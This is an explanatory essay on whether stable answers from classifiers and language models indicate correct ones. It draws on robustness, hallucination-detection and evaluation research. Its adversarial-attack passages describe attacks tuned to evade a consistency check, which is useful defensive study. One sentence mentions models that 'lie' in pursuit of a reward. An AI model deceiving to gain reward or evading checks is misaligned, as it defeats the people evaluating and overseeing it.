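Psychologists have long worked with the same one-sided relation. In classical test theory, a person's score is the sum of a stable part and a random part. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the stable part, and one common measure of *validity* is the correlation between the scores and whatever the test is meant to measure. If the random part is unrelated to that target, then:

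validity = √reliability × correlation between the stable part and the target

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.64 can have a validity of at most 0.8. Low reliability therefore rules out high validity, but even perfect reliability does not guarantee it. Adults' shoe size, for example, is very repeatable but useless as a measure of vocabulary. Test theorists traditionally call the stable part of a score the "true score". Like "reliable", this term can suggest that the score is correct, but it means the person's average over imagined repetitions of the test, which need not reflect what the test is meant to measure. Even a perfect correlation with the correct values does not rule out systematic error. The carpenter's readings correlate perfectly with the real lengths, although each is two centimetres short.

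### Fewer flips, more errors

To see how far flips and errors can diverge, consider two invented models that each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions in two wordings.

| | Stable-correct | Stable-wrong | Flipping | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 700 | 250 | 50 | 5% | 72.5% |
| Model Y | 800 | 50 | 150 | 15% | 87.5% |

Each flipping question contributes one right answer and one wrong one, so X gives 2 × 700 + 50 = 1,450 right answers out of 2,000, and Y gives 2 × 800 + 150 = 1,750. A buyer who chose by flip rate would take X, which flips a third as often as Y but gives 550 wrong answers, compared with Y's 250. From the flips alone, the error rate must be at least 2.5% for X and 7.5% for Y. X's actual error rate is 27.5%, eleven times its minimum, while Y's is 12.5%, less than twice its minimum.

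The difference also affects how well flips warn a user of errors. Suppose a user asks every question in both wordings and sets aside any answer that changes. X answers 300 questions wrongly in at least one wording, and this check catches 50 of them. Y does so on 200 questions, and the check catches 150. Among the answers that pass, Y is right 94% of the time (800 of 850), up from 87.5% without the check. X is right 74% of the time (700 of 950), hardly better than without it. The check therefore helps much less with X, even though X changes its answers less often and so looks more stable.

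A third model, which needs no medical knowledge, answers "no" to every question like "Is there a pneumothorax?". If 5% of the 1,000 patients have one, this model is 95% accurate and never flips, so it beats X and Y on both figures. But it misses all 50 patients with a collapsed lung. Reporting task performance next to agreement, as Hejabi and colleagues do, would not reveal this problem, because the model's overall accuracy is also high. A model that found 45 of the 50 cases and raised false alarms for 95 of the other 950 patients would be far more useful, but it would be only 90% accurate and would probably flip sometimes.

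An evaluator can expose the constant model by computing accuracy separately for patients with the condition (0%) and without it (100%). The flip rate cannot expose it, because it is zero whatever the mix of patients. If half of them had a pneumothorax, the model's accuracy would fall to 50%, but its flip rate would not change. A model that always answered "yes" to the original 1,000 questions would also have a flip rate of zero, with an accuracy of 5%.

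### Stability under attack

Researchers who study *adversarial examples* have dealt with this problem in more formal terms. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, in order to make a classifier give the wrong label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define three kinds of error for a classifier with two labels:

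- *Natural error* is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
- *Boundary error* is the share that it gets right although some input within a small distance ε would receive the other label.
- *Robust error* is the share for which it gives the wrong label either to the input itself or to some input within that distance.

An input that counts toward robust error is either wrong already or right but possible to flip. It cannot be both, so:

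robust error = natural error + boundary error

Boundary error resembles a flip rate, but it counts only flips away from a correct answer. If the classifier gets an input wrong and no small alteration can change its answer, that input adds to the natural error but not to the boundary error.

The same split applies to models X and Y if the only allowed change is switching to the second wording. Assume that each model answers the first wording correctly on half of the questions where its answer flips.

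| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 27.5% | 2.5% | 30% |
| Model Y | 12.5% | 7.5% | 20% |

Y's boundary error is three times X's, yet its robust error is lower because it makes so many fewer mistakes to begin with.

Zhang and colleagues also built a toy problem in which a constant classifier has a lower robust error than a perfect one. The inputs are points on a line divided into strips of width ε, whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0, but every point lies within ε of the edge of its strip, so a small move can always change the label. Its boundary error and robust error are therefore both 100%. A classifier that labels every point "positive" has a boundary error of 0 and a natural error of 50%, the same as random guessing, so its robust error is 50%.

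The comparison is unfair to the perfect classifier when a point moves across an edge. The correct label changes and the classifier's answer changes with it, but the robust error still compares that answer with the starting point's label. The example still shows that the constant classifier has no boundary error and is wrong half the time. The paper's proposed training method has one term for accuracy and another for stability, and in the toy problem it tends toward the constant classifier as the weight on stability grows.

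Some researchers go beyond measuring stability and prove it. When an attack on a classifier fails, a better attack might still succeed. A *robustness certificate* is a guarantee that no alteration within a stated distance will change the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain one for large image classifiers. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The label that this classifier gives most often becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of noisy copies (more than half) would receive the winning label, then the smoothed answer stays the same for every alteration smaller than:

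R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, R is about 1, so an attacker could change 100 pixels by 25 out of 255 brightness levels each without affecting the answer.

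This calculation doesn't use the correct label. If the image shows a pelican and 97.7% of the noisy copies are classified as "toucan", the formula certifies "toucan" out to the same distance. The certified distance grows as the classifier makes the same mistake on more of the copies. When Cohen and colleagues discuss how many noisy copies a certificate requires, their most favourable case is a classifier that gives every possible image the same label. Its answer is stable at any distance, and their method could certify it out to 4σ with about 100,000 copies.

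They count correctness separately. Their *certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies out to a given distance. On ImageNet, one of their classifiers labelled 67% of images correctly, and it both labelled correctly and certified 49% out to a distance of 0.5. Both figures require the true labels. The published figures don't show how many of the wrongly labelled images would also have been certified.

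A version of their procedure that uses only 100 noisy copies gives some idea of how often confident mistakes occur. It abstains if no label is clearly ahead. On ImageNet it was right on 65% of images, abstained on 12% and gave a wrong label on the other 23%. The researchers had set the abstention rule to keep the chance of "returning an incorrect answer" to at most 0.1%, but "incorrect" here means different from the smoothed classifier's own answer. For nearly all of the 23%, the procedure correctly identified the smoothed classifier's answer, but that answer was wrong.

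*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still defines a certificate relative to the model's own top prediction. It notes that a certificate ensures stability within the stated distance, but that a prediction without one is not necessarily vulnerable.

In practice, a large distance to a label change is still some evidence that the label is right. *RAT* (2025) finds that this distance is smaller for incorrectly classified images than for correctly classified ones on several networks and datasets. On many benchmarks, the distance also separates right answers from wrong ones better than other common confidence scores. But these results show a tendency in particular networks, and no certificate guarantees it for a given image.

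### Language models that repeat a mistake

Suppose a language model has learned from many web pages that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It will probably repeat the claim however often someone asks, and rewording the question won't change the answer if every wording brings up the same false belief. Several research groups have studied errors like this, but most of them repeated the same question word for word, so their results concern the noise floor more directly than the flip rate.

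The method that the clinical review recommends comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked a model the same question ten times, changing only the random seed that influences its choice of words, and used a second language model to group answers with the same meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group. If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, the *semantic entropy* is:

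SE = − [sum over all groups c of P(c) × ln P(c)]

One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answers correctly with "KRAS G12C" and sometimes wrongly with "KRAS G12D". If seven of ten answers were G12C and three were G12D, the entropy estimated from those counts would be 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten were G12C, and also if all ten were G12D, even though every answer would be wrong in the second case.

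Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. They exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, where it "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or where its reasoning fails systematically. They write that the method does not guarantee factual answers, because it doesn't help when outputs are "systematically bad". They mention rephrasing the question as a possible extension but do not test it.

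Even so, semantic entropy predicted errors fairly well, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Because it did this well on a test that included consistent errors, which it is unsuited to detect, the researchers concluded that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the total. That conclusion applies to the models they used, which included Llama 2 and had at most 70 billion parameters.

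Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at the errors that this approach leaves out. When a model's most probable answer to a trivia or science question was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

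Repetition may therefore expose a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 200 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 50 and 100. The larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but two thirds of its errors are self-consistent, compared with one third of the small model's. Both families date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to current models. The study did not establish why the errors persist, but it suggests misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes.

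They then tested four ways of detecting errors: semantic entropy, the average probability of the words in the answer, the model's response when asked whether its answer was true, and a *probe*, a small network trained to recognize errors from the model's internal activity. The table shows the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions. The probe was trained and tested on questions from the same set.

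| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Word probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's own judgement | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition of self-consistent errors. The researchers selected these errors because the samples agreed, and semantic entropy detects errors by measuring disagreement among samples. It can even do worse than chance, since some correct answers vary in meaning and therefore look less certain than the errors. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors. Only the probe stayed well above chance throughout, and it had to be trained on answers already labeled right or wrong.

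Whether an error counts as "self-consistent" also depends on how the model is sampled. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1. A higher temperature makes a model choose less probable words more often. Taking only 15 samples can also miss an occasional change. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will give it in all 15 samples with probability 0.95^15, or 46%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent would therefore have varied with more samples or a higher temperature.

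Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama was not necessarily right on the rest, and it is a much larger model. But the result suggests that many of these errors are specific to one model, so comparing its answers with a second model's can reveal errors that repeated answers from the first do not. When Tan and colleagues trained a second probe on another model's internal activity and combined it with the first probe, AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

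Answers that stay the same under resampling could still change when the wording changes, as happened when Sadanandan and Behzadan ran chest X-ray models with almost no randomness. The study by Tan and colleagues therefore cannot show how many errors would persist under paraphrasing.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) comes closer by varying the paraphrase, the instructions and how the model picks its words. The paper calls an error a "semantic illusion" if any variation produces the correct answer, and a "confabulation" if none does, although Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that change arbitrarily. In a new evaluation of 14 methods for handling hallucinations on two language models, the methods were poor at detecting the errors that no variation corrected, and these errors were also the hardest to reduce, even when the models received outside knowledge.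 Not all of these errors are stable, because a model can pick a different wrong option for each wording unless the question is yes-or-no, which leaves only one wrong answer.

The paraphrase study by Lunardi and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how common stable-wrong answers are. On average, their models were wrong on 46% of the first paraphrases, and across six versions they changed their answers on at most about 30% of the questions in any test. Even if the models got the first paraphrase wrong on every question where they flipped, they gave the same wrong answer to all six versions of at least about 46 − 30 = 16% of questions. The true share is higher if they got the first paraphrase right on some of the flipping questions, and lower if the answer key contains mistakes, because a model that consistently gives the right answer to a mislabelled question also counts as stable-wrong.

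## When stability does track correctness

Suppose a model answers some multiple-choice questions correctly in any wording, and on the rest picks one of K options at random every time. Each random answer is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. Two random answers to the same question differ with the same probability, because the second has one chance in K of matching the first. Pairwise disagreement therefore equals the error rate, so you can estimate the error rate without an answer key. If the model picks at random on 40% of four-option questions, 30% of its answers are wrong and 30% of its answer pairs disagree.

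Stability tracks correctness to some extent because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones. A model that has learned the answer can give it every time, while a model that hasn't may choose a different option each time. But models also give some wrong answers consistently, and how much that matters depends on the use. There is strong evidence that more stable models tend to be more accurate, which helps a hospital choosing between two models. A radiologist looking at a single answer can also take some reassurance if it stays the same when the question is reworded, but the model's confidence is usually a better guide and takes only one run to compute.

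### Stable models are usually more accurate

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, from older convolutional networks to what were then the newest transformers. They turned each photograph by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or removed its colour, and compared the classifier's output before and after. Their measure is called *effective invariance*. If p is the classifier's confidence in its label for the original and p′ its confidence in its label for the altered copy, then:

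EI = √(p × p′) if the two labels are the same, and 0 if they differ

If a classifier labels a photograph "toucan" with confidence 0.9 and the rotated copy "toucan" with confidence 0.4, it scores 0.6 for that image. If it labels the copy "pelican" instead, it scores 0, whatever its confidence. The classifier's overall score is the average over all the images, and calculating it doesn't use the correct labels.

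On eight image test sets, classifiers with higher effective invariance were also more accurate. The sets were the usual ImageNet validation set, three later re-collections of it, and four others containing sketches, blurred photographs, artistic renderings, and photographs selected because a standard network got them wrong. For rotation, the correlation was above 0.88 on every test set, and for removing colour it was above 0.84 on every set reported (these figures use an accuracy scale stretched near 0% and 100%). On the two hardest sets, where 83 of the classifiers got less than 20% right, the rank correlation fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. The link also held for a single classifier across several test sets, so an engineer with unlabelled photographs from a new source could use effective invariance to estimate a classifier's accuracy on them.

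Unlike a flip rate, effective invariance also depends on confidence. For a classifier that never flips, it is an average of confidences, and confidence tends to follow accuracy by itself. Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between the two full sets of probabilities that ignores whether the top label changed. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on one test set but only between −0.30 and 0.13 on three others, while the correlation for effective invariance stayed above 0.9 on all four. The result therefore depends on how one measures stability, and this comparison doesn't show how well a plain flip rate would have done. Classifiers trained on larger image collections were also more accurate and more invariant, which suggests that better training produces both.

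Kalita and Singh (2026) found a weaker link in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*. They changed the images much more gently, for example by rotating them two degrees or brightening them by 10%. Across 16 combinations of four networks and four sets of images, accuracy correlated with their consistency score at 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.87. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why the link was weaker.

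The strongest recent evidence comes from language models. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, the source of the terms "stable-correct" and "stable-wrong", Ok and colleagues ran 41 open models from seven families on 12 multiple-choice tests. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on), so that each option appeared once under each letter. They took the most probable letter as the answer, which removes random variation, and computed the any-flip rate over the rotations. One question asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose A in all four rotations, so it was right when A stood for "heat" and wrong when A stood for "electrical", "solar" or "light".

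Each model had one flip rate and one accuracy per test, which gave 446 pairs. The rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95, where −1 would mean that a higher flip rate always came with lower accuracy.

This correlation reflects differences between tests as well as between models. Easy tests make most models both accurate and stable, so the correlation could be strong even if flip rate were useless for comparing models on any one test. To check this, the researchers used the six tests run on all 41 models and compared each model's flip rate on one test with its average accuracy on the other five. The correlation across models averaged −0.89, so a model that flips less on one test tends to be more accurate on the others. When they instead measured flip rate on four fifths of a test's questions and accuracy on the remaining fifth, the correlation was −0.94.

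Some of the link between stability and accuracy is arithmetic, because a model that makes few errors has few opportunities to flip. To measure how much, Ok and colleagues divided each flip rate by the highest value that the model's accuracy allowed, shuffled these ratios among the pairs, and recomputed the correlation.

| Tests | Actual correlation | Typical correlation after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
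| Two options | −0.74 | −0.76 |
| Four options, accuracy above 75% | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Four options, accuracy of 75% or less | −0.88 | 0 |
| Ten options | −0.98 | 0 |

In the top two rows, the limit on flips can explain the whole correlation. In the bottom two, accuracy places no real limit on the flip rate, yet the more accurate models still flipped less. An inaccurate model can mathematically still be stable. The high correlation means that few of these 41 models combined low accuracy with a low flip rate, a pattern that may not hold for other models.

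The largest of the open models had 72 billion parameters, and the same test is harder to run on current commercial models. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models the same questions twice in one order, then in other orders. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 1.6% when it changed. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for GPT-6 Luna. Only Luna's answers clearly varied more when the order changed than when it stayed the same. Ok and colleagues therefore left these models out of the comparison, so the study doesn't show whether the link between stability and correctness holds for them.

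A buyer who already knows a model's accuracy learns little more from its stability. Kalita and Singh tested 13 classifiers on clean images and on images with several kinds of corruption. Accuracy on the clean images predicted the classifiers' ranking on the corrupted ones almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. With accuracy held constant, consistency on the clean images had a correlation of only 0.08 with accuracy on the corrupted ones. Flip rates are most useful for comparing models when labelled data are unavailable.

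### Removing flips from a model

If accurate models flip less, making a model flip less might also make it more accurate. Ok and colleagues tested this without changing the model itself. For each order of the options, they also gave the model the question with the options reversed, multiplied the two probabilities that each option received, and picked the option with the largest product.

Suppose that in one order the correct option gets a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one gets 0.40, while in the reverse order they get 0.30 and 0.55. The model is right in the first order and wrong in the second. The combined method multiplies each option's two probabilities, which gives 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135 for the correct option and 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 for the wrong one. It therefore picks the wrong option in both orders, which removes the flip but also loses the correct answer the model gave in the first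 order.

Both outcomes were common. On the tests with at least three options, about 16 of every 100 questions stopped flipping and one started. Of those 16, roughly ten settled on the right option and six on a wrong one. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, and the share of stable-wrong questions rose by 6.2 points. Accuracy rose so little because the flipping questions had already been answered correctly in some orders. Settling on the right option corrected only the remaining orders, and those gains were partly offset by questions that settled on a wrong option and lost any correct answers they used to get.

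In about nine of ten questions that became stably wrong, the model settled on the option it had already chosen most often across the different orders. About two in five of these questions had already been wrong in every order, with the answer moving only between wrong options. The method therefore mostly strengthened preferences the model already had. This helps when the preference is right, which it was more often than not, but the drop in flips greatly overstates the gain in accuracy.

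A majority vote can reduce the flip rate to zero for any model, good or bad. If a developer always puts each question to the model in the same set of orders and reports the most common answer, the reported answer cannot depend on the order in which the question arrived.

Other corrections reduce the effect of option order but barely change the flip rate. One of them, PriDe, uses a small sample of questions to estimate how much a model favours certain letters, then divides this preference out of the probabilities. Without correction, moving all the correct answers to the same letter could change accuracy by 16.7 points, depending on the letter. PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points. In the comparison across models, differences in ability probably drive both accuracy and stability, but a method applied to a single model can change its stability while leaving its ability mostly unchanged. Training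 a model to give consistent answers raises the same difficulty.

### Disagreement as an estimate of the error rate

Under the know-or-guess model, we could calculate the error rate directly from the disagreement, whereas flip rate otherwise only lets us rank models. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the error rate of separately trained image classifiers can be approximately read from their disagreement. They trained two networks of the same design and counted how often the two gave different labels to the same unlabelled images. Disagreements between two models are not flips, but the arithmetic is similar.

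Two networks with the same error rate can have a disagreement rate anywhere from zero, if they make identical mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never err on the same image. The measured disagreement was close to the error rate. The table shows averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Difference between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement |
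|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

The know-or-guess picture doesn't explain this. Disagreement between networks is higher than the error rate on many individual images and lower on many others. These differences cancel out overall, and Jiang and colleagues proved that they must if the networks as a group are *calibrated*. Suppose very many trained networks classify each image as a cat or not a cat. The group is calibrated if, among the images that a share q of the networks label as cats, a share q are cats.

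When 80% of the networks call an image a cat, two randomly chosen networks disagree about whether it is a cat with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. By calibration, 80% of such images are cats, and 20% of the networks get them wrong. The other 20% are not cats, and 80% of the networks get those wrong. The average error rate on these images is therefore also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. For any share q of networks that say "cat", the disagreement rate and the error rate both equal 2q(1 − q), so they are also equal when averaged over all images.

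The same proof would work for one model answering randomly chosen wordings, since it needs only two independent draws from the same distribution of answers. But calibration would then be a very demanding condition, because at q = 1 it requires that whenever every wording gets the same answer, that answer is right. The models that Lunardi and colleagues tested with paraphrases clearly failed this condition.

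Disagreement between separately trained networks can also fail to match their error rate. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on another. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error rate in most combinations, but not when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

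Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argued that the calibration condition fails where people need it most. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and was worse still on images from a different source. Checking whether calibration holds on new data requires correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this circularity to their list of caveats after reading a draft of the note.

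In their reply, Kirsch and Gal also found that the error rate rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, even where calibration was poor, and concluded that calibration does not explain this relationship. Disagreement between separately trained networks therefore remains a useful rough guide to error on familiar kinds of data. On unfamiliar data, a user would need labels to check any guarantee that disagreement tracks error.

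### Whether a stable answer is more likely to be right

A correlation across models does not help someone judge a single answer. Kalita and Singh studied individual predictions by making six slight changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, a little more brightness, a little more contrast, faint noise, a faint blur, and JPEG compression. They defined *label stability* as the share of the six changes that leave the predicted label the same. They asked whether label stability separates right predictions from wrong ones better than the confidence from a single run on the original image.

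A short derivation explains why it might not. A classifier computes a score for every label, picks the label with the highest score, and converts the scores into probabilities. The *margin* γ is the gap between the top two scores. Suppose that changing the image moves the winning label's score by d₁ and another label's score by d₂. The other label can only overtake if it gains at least γ on the winner, so a flip requires:

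γ ≤ d₂ − d₁ ≤ |d₁| + |d₂| ≤ √2 × D

Here D is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the scores. The last step holds because the sum of two positive numbers is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares.

For example, a classifier gives "toucan" a score of 5.0 and "pelican" 4.2, so the margin is 0.8. A slight blur lowers "toucan" by 0.3, raises "pelican" by 0.4, and does not change the other scores. D is then 0.5, and √2 × 0.5 is about 0.71. This is less than 0.8, so no change of that size could have caused a flip, whichever scores it affected. With a margin of 0.6, the same blur would have changed the answer.

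A flip therefore depends on the margin and on how far the scores move. The first run already gives the margin, so stability can add information only if the scores move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same original scores. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting images into ten groups with similar margins. Within the groups, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. Wrong predictions flipped more often mainly because their margins were smaller.

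The next table compares the scores for four convolutional networks, each on four image datasets. The researchers took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on each dataset. The combined score averages label stability with a measure of how little the confidence changed.

| AUROC for detecting errors | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs | Intel landscapes and streets | Retinal scans | Average |
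|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label stability | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.683 | 0.616 | 0.700 |
| Combined score | 0.802 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.693 | 0.819 |
| Confidence | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |

On every set, stable predictions were more likely to be right, so the intuition behind consistency checks is sound. But confidence predicted correctness better throughout, and it needs one run instead of seven. In practice, the six extra runs made the procedure 8 to 15 times slower. Label stability can also take only seven values, and most images kept their label under all six changes, so a large share of right and wrong predictions tied for the top score.

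The ties matter most among confident predictions, where a second check would be most useful. In each run, about 600 of the 1,000 images had a confidence of at least 0.90, and about 15 of those predictions were wrong. Label stability separated these errors from the correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance, while the margin still reached 0.773. The exact figures are uncertain because each run had so few errors, but the derivation gives reason to expect this pattern, since slight changes rarely overcome a large margin whether the prediction is right or wrong.

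Averaging a model's confidence over the extra runs can detect errors better than counting flips. For 14 classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, confidence averaged over slightly shifted and mirrored copies of each image detected errors with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for confidence on the original alone. In a separate group of 13 classifiers, averaged confidence only matched ordinary confidence, at 0.865, while counting how often the copies received the same label gave 0.742.

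Kalita and Singh also turned the inequality into a certificate that requires no extra runs on the image being certified. They applied the six changes to 1,000 other images, without using labels, and recorded √2 × D for the change that moved each image's scores the most. They set a threshold that about 95% of these values did not exceed. A prediction on a new image of the same kind is certified if its margin is above the threshold. The chance that a prediction is certified and flips anyway is at most 5%, and in the tests it was 0.02%. The procedure certified 23% of predictions, and 98.9% of these were right, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The guarantee covers only flips, and the high accuracy comes from the large margins. Easy images may also have contributed, since the share of certified predictions ranged from 1% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 64% for transformers on STL-10.

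Language models show a similar connection between small margins and flips. In the option-order study, the probability gap between a model's top two options in the original order distinguished flipping questions from stable ones with a median AUROC of 0.85. It separated flipping questions from stable-correct ones better (0.88) than from stable-wrong ones (0.70). The gap therefore tends to be larger for wrong answers that a model repeats in every order than for answers that flip, though the difference is less clear than for repeated correct answers.

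Confidence is not always easy to obtain, because many commercial language models do not reveal their probabilities and the same answer to an open question can take many forms. Measuring consistency may then be worth the extra model runs. In *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023) wrote paraphrases of factual questions by hand and measured whether a model's answers to them agreed in meaning. They combined this with other measures that earlier work had linked to accuracy to predict, without a reference answer, whether the model would answer a question correctly. On five language models, the combination clearly outperformed the baselines. This supports using consistency as one signal among several, but it doesn't show that consistency would have done as well alone.

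### When confidence is misleading

Stability adds more information when damage to the input has made the model's confidence unreliable. Kalita and Singh ran the 14 classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 photographs damaged in 19 ways. On the four kinds of noise, the classifiers' average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and the combined score detected errors better than the margin did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. On blurred images, the combined score did worse by about 0.04.

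A slight blur was the most useful test on noisy images because it removes some of the noise. If the prediction changes once the noise is fainter, the noise probably caused the original prediction. A score based on the blur alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Two noisy images with the same margin can react very differently to blurring, so the movement of the scores in the inequality now provides information that the margin lacks.

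Users benefit only if they know what kind of damage to expect. The researchers trained a small statistical model to combine the consistency measures with confidence. Training it on labelled images with the same kind of noise raised AUROC by 0.13 over confidence alone. The gain shrank to 0.009 with training on clean images only, and to 0.002 with training on every kind of damage except noise. Making all six changes more severe made the combined score steadily worse at detecting errors on clean images.

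Deliberate attacks are the other exception. An adversarial image often makes a classifier extremely confident in the wrong label. The researchers predicted that consistency would detect such images better than confidence, and it did. When attacks changed each pixel by at most 2 out of 255 brightness levels, the combined score distinguished clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence scored 0.37, which is worse than chance, because the classifiers were often surer of the attacked images. With changes of up to 8 levels, the combined score reached 0.73 and confidence 0.02.

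An attacker who knows about the check can also try to keep the model's prediction stable. When Kalita and Singh gave this aim a high weight in the attack, predictions on the attacked images became more stable than those on clean images, and the AUROC of the combined score fell to 0.09 at 4 brightness levels. But only 6% of these attacks still changed the predicted label, compared with 98% of attacks that ignored the check. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind and do not claim that the check would withstand a better one.

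### Stable and wrong on retinal scans

The retinal scans in the same study show that stability can be much higher than accuracy even on ordinary, undamaged images. The scans are small pictures of the back of the eye in four classes: abnormal blood vessels, swelling, yellowish deposits called drusen, and normal. Seven classifiers built on ImageNet networks labeled only 57% to 66% of the scans correctly, but they kept the same label through 91% to 94% of the slight changes.

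Training on everyday photographs does not seem to explain why the networks were more stable than accurate on retinal scans. A network trained only on the scans was also far more stable than accurate, with 95% label stability and 75% accuracy. When the researchers stopped its training at the point where it was as accurate as the corresponding ImageNet network, the gap between its accuracy and its combined score was about the same.

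The mix of classes explained more. In the training scans, 47% were normal and only 8% showed drusen, while the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. As a result, the classifiers seldom predicted drusen. One correctly classified only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers. A bias toward common classes does not depend on brightness or blur, so slight changes to the image don't reveal it.

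Kalita and Singh corrected for the mix by adding log(test share / training share) to each class's score. This raises the drusen score by log(0.25 / 0.08), or about 1.1, and lowers the normal score by about 0.6. Averaged over 33 runs, the correction increased the share of drusen scans that the classifiers recognized from 14% to 53% and closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and the combined score. They describe the remaining gap but do not explain it.

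Researchers deliberately made a classifier unreliable on birds and cats by removing 98% of those pictures from its CIFAR-10 training set. On a test set with the usual balance of classes, it recognized only 9% of the birds and cats, but its label stayed the same under 82% of slight changes to those pictures.

The test made predictions look slightly more stable than they were, because the two-degree rotation did not change the scans. The scans are only 28 pixels wide, so the rotation moves even the corner pixels by less than half a pixel horizontally or vertically, and rounding to the nearest pixel returns them all to their original positions. One of the six changes therefore counted as a success for every scan. Leaving it out lowers average label stability for the four convolutional networks from 92.3% to 90.7%. The choice of change mattered far more than this correction. Faint noise flipped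 21.9% of the same networks' predictions, so a test based only on noise would have put their stability at 78%, compared with 100% for one based only on rotation.

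## Stable answers that rest on the wrong evidence

A model can give the right answer to every wording of a question without using the evidence that should decide it. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that takes an image and a question, is an extreme case. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked it whether various findings were present on chest X-rays, and it always answered "yes". It therefore scored 100% on a test set of 80 X-rays that all showed the finding in question, while three radiologists scored 59%, 74% and 81%.

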